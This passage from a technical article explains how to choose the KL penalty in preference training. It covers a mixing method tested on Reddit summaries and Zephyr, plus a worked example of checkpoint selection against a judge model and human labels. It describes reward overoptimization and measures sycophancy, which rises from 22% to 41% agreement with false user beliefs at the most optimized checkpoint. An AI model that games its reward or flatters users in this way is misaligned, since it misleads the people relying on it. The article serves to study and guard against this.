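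Liu and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries. They trained a policy at β = 0.1 and used mixing to imitate six values from 0.01 to 0.2. They also trained policies at the other values for comparison. Google's PaLM 2 compared summaries of 1,000 posts. The mixed and retrained models had similar win rates, and both showed that a β below 0.1 would be better. With 1,000 comparisons, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the test could have missed differences of a few points. A second measure was how often a model gave the human-preferred summary the higher probability per token. On this measure, the mixed and retrained models diverged more and more as λ rose above 1. Large values of λ also produced incoherent text in other tasks.

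They then used mixing to help choose β for Zephyr, an open chat model originally trained using DPO with a β of 0.1. The results suggested that doubling β to 0.2 would do almost as well on a conversation benchmark. When they retrained the model at 0.2, it scored 7.23, compared with 7.37 for the original. It also kept more of its math ability.

Mixing doubles the time and memory needed to generate text, so Liu and colleagues suggest using it to find promising values and retraining only at those. For a small team, mixing works best with one fairly weak penalty and values of λ below 1, where the error is smaller. The derivation assumes that training reached the ideal policy for its β. If the run stopped well before that, mixing still shows what less optimization would do, but the result doesn't correspond to a penalty of β/λ.

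### A worked example

A hypothetical team is training an 8-billion-parameter assistant against a reward model trained on 40,000 comparisons. A GPT model labeled those comparisons, so the team uses a judge from another developer. The team rescales the rewards so that their standard deviation across responses to the same prompt is 1.

People first label 400 pairs. The judge agrees with them on 79% of ordinary pairs and on 74% of pairs that include a best-of-64 response. The 5-point difference has a standard error of about 4 points, so the team can't tell whether the judge is worse on the best-of-64 pairs.

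For the probe, the team draws 256 responses to each of 300 prompts and has the judge compare each response with a separate response from the reference policy. It then trains for 1,000 steps at β = 0.05, and again at β = 0.15. The judge compares each checkpoint in the table with the reference policy on the same 1,600 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 1.2 points.

| Candidate | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in proxy reward | Win rate by the judge |
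|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 58.0% |
| Best-of-16 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 61.0% |
| Best-of-32 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 61.3% |
| Best-of-64 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 60.4% |
| β = 0.05, step 100 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 53.9% |
| β = 0.05, step 200 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 57.6% |
| β = 0.05, step 300 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 60.9% |
| β = 0.05, step 400 | 11 | 2.7 | 63.0% |
| β = 0.05, step 600 | 25 | 3.8 | 64.1% |
| β = 0.05, step 800 | 43 | 4.6 | 61.2% |
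| β = 0.05, step 1,000 | 62 | 5.3 | 57.0% |
| β = 0.15, step 1,000 | 13 | 3.0 | 62.7% |

The best-of-n curve peaks at a proxy gain of about 2.1, which training passes soon after step 300. Quality keeps improving after that, and the highest measured win rate is 64.1% at step 600. One standard error below that is 62.9%. Step 400 is the earliest checkpoint above 62.9% and has less than half the KL divergence of step 600, so the team picks it.

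The run at β = 0.15 ends close to where the first run was at step 400, in both KL divergence and quality. The stronger penalty apparently did little more than stop the policy earlier. The team also mixes the step-600 policy with the reference policy. The win rate is 63.2% at λ = 0.75 and 60.8% at λ = 0.5. These results give no reason to train with a third value of β.

Step 300 might be just as good a choice as step 400. Their win rates imply that step 400 would win a direct contest about 52% of the time, and detecting so small a difference would take around 4,000 comparisons. The team instead uses its human labels to check whether people also find the decline that the judge measured. The judge's figures imply that step 400 should beat step 1,000 in 56% of comparisons. In 500 human comparisons it wins 61%, about two standard errors more. People seem to rate the heavily optimized policy lower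 than the judge does, which is another reason to avoid step 600.

Finally, the team compares step 400 with the reference policy on 1,000 new prompts, using both people and the judge. Step 400's win rate according to the judge falls from 63.0% to 62.5%, so choosing the checkpoint by its judge score had inflated the rate only a little, if at all. People prefer step 400 in 59.4% of comparisons, with a 95% interval from 56.4% to 62.4%. The remaining gap of about 3 points is a disagreement between the judge and people, so the team publishes the human win rate of 59.4%.

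The team had decided in advance to reject any policy that became much more sycophantic. On 300 prompts in which the user states a false belief, the reference policy agrees 22% of the time, compared with 24% for the step 400 checkpoint and 41% for the step 1,000 checkpoint. Repeating the run with another seed gives 9.8 nats and a judged win rate of 61.7% at step 400. One repeat isn't enough to measure how much runs vary, but a much worse result would have been a warning.

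In all, the team has trained for 2,400 steps and collected 1,900 human labels, which took 95 hours at three minutes each. The judge has made about 95,000 comparisons, most of them for the best-of-n probe. A team with a smaller budget could use fewer prompts for the probe, which only has to find a rough reference point.

### What to report

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) offers a model for reporting in its checklist of 32 questions for scientific studies that use machine learning. The questions cover how researchers tuned their settings, how they selected the final model, why their selection metric suits the task, and how uncertain the results are. Checklists may change what people disclose. About half of the papers submitted to the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2018 came with code and data, and the share rose above 75% after the conference introduced a checklist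 the next year.

For the strength of optimization, a short list is enough. The entries use the invented team's figures.

- **Values:** β = 0.05 on a reward with a standard deviation of 1 per prompt, with the penalty summed over tokens; 400 steps; the learning rate, batch size and maximum response length.
- **Ranges tried:** β of 0.05 and 0.15, seven checkpoints from step 100 to step 1,000 at the lower value, and two mixtures with the reference policy.
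- **KL reached:** 11 nats per response from the model before preference training, measured at the sampling temperature used in training.
- **Gold measure:** the judge's name and version, the model that labeled the reward model's data, and the judge's 79% and 74% agreement with people.
- **Number of labels:** 1,600 judge comparisons per checkpoint on shared prompts, and 1,900 human labels, of which 1,000 were on new prompts after the choice.
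- **Selection rule:** the lowest KL divergence within one standard error of the best win rate, fixed in advance, with the judge's win rate before (63.0%) and after (62.5%) fresh prompts.
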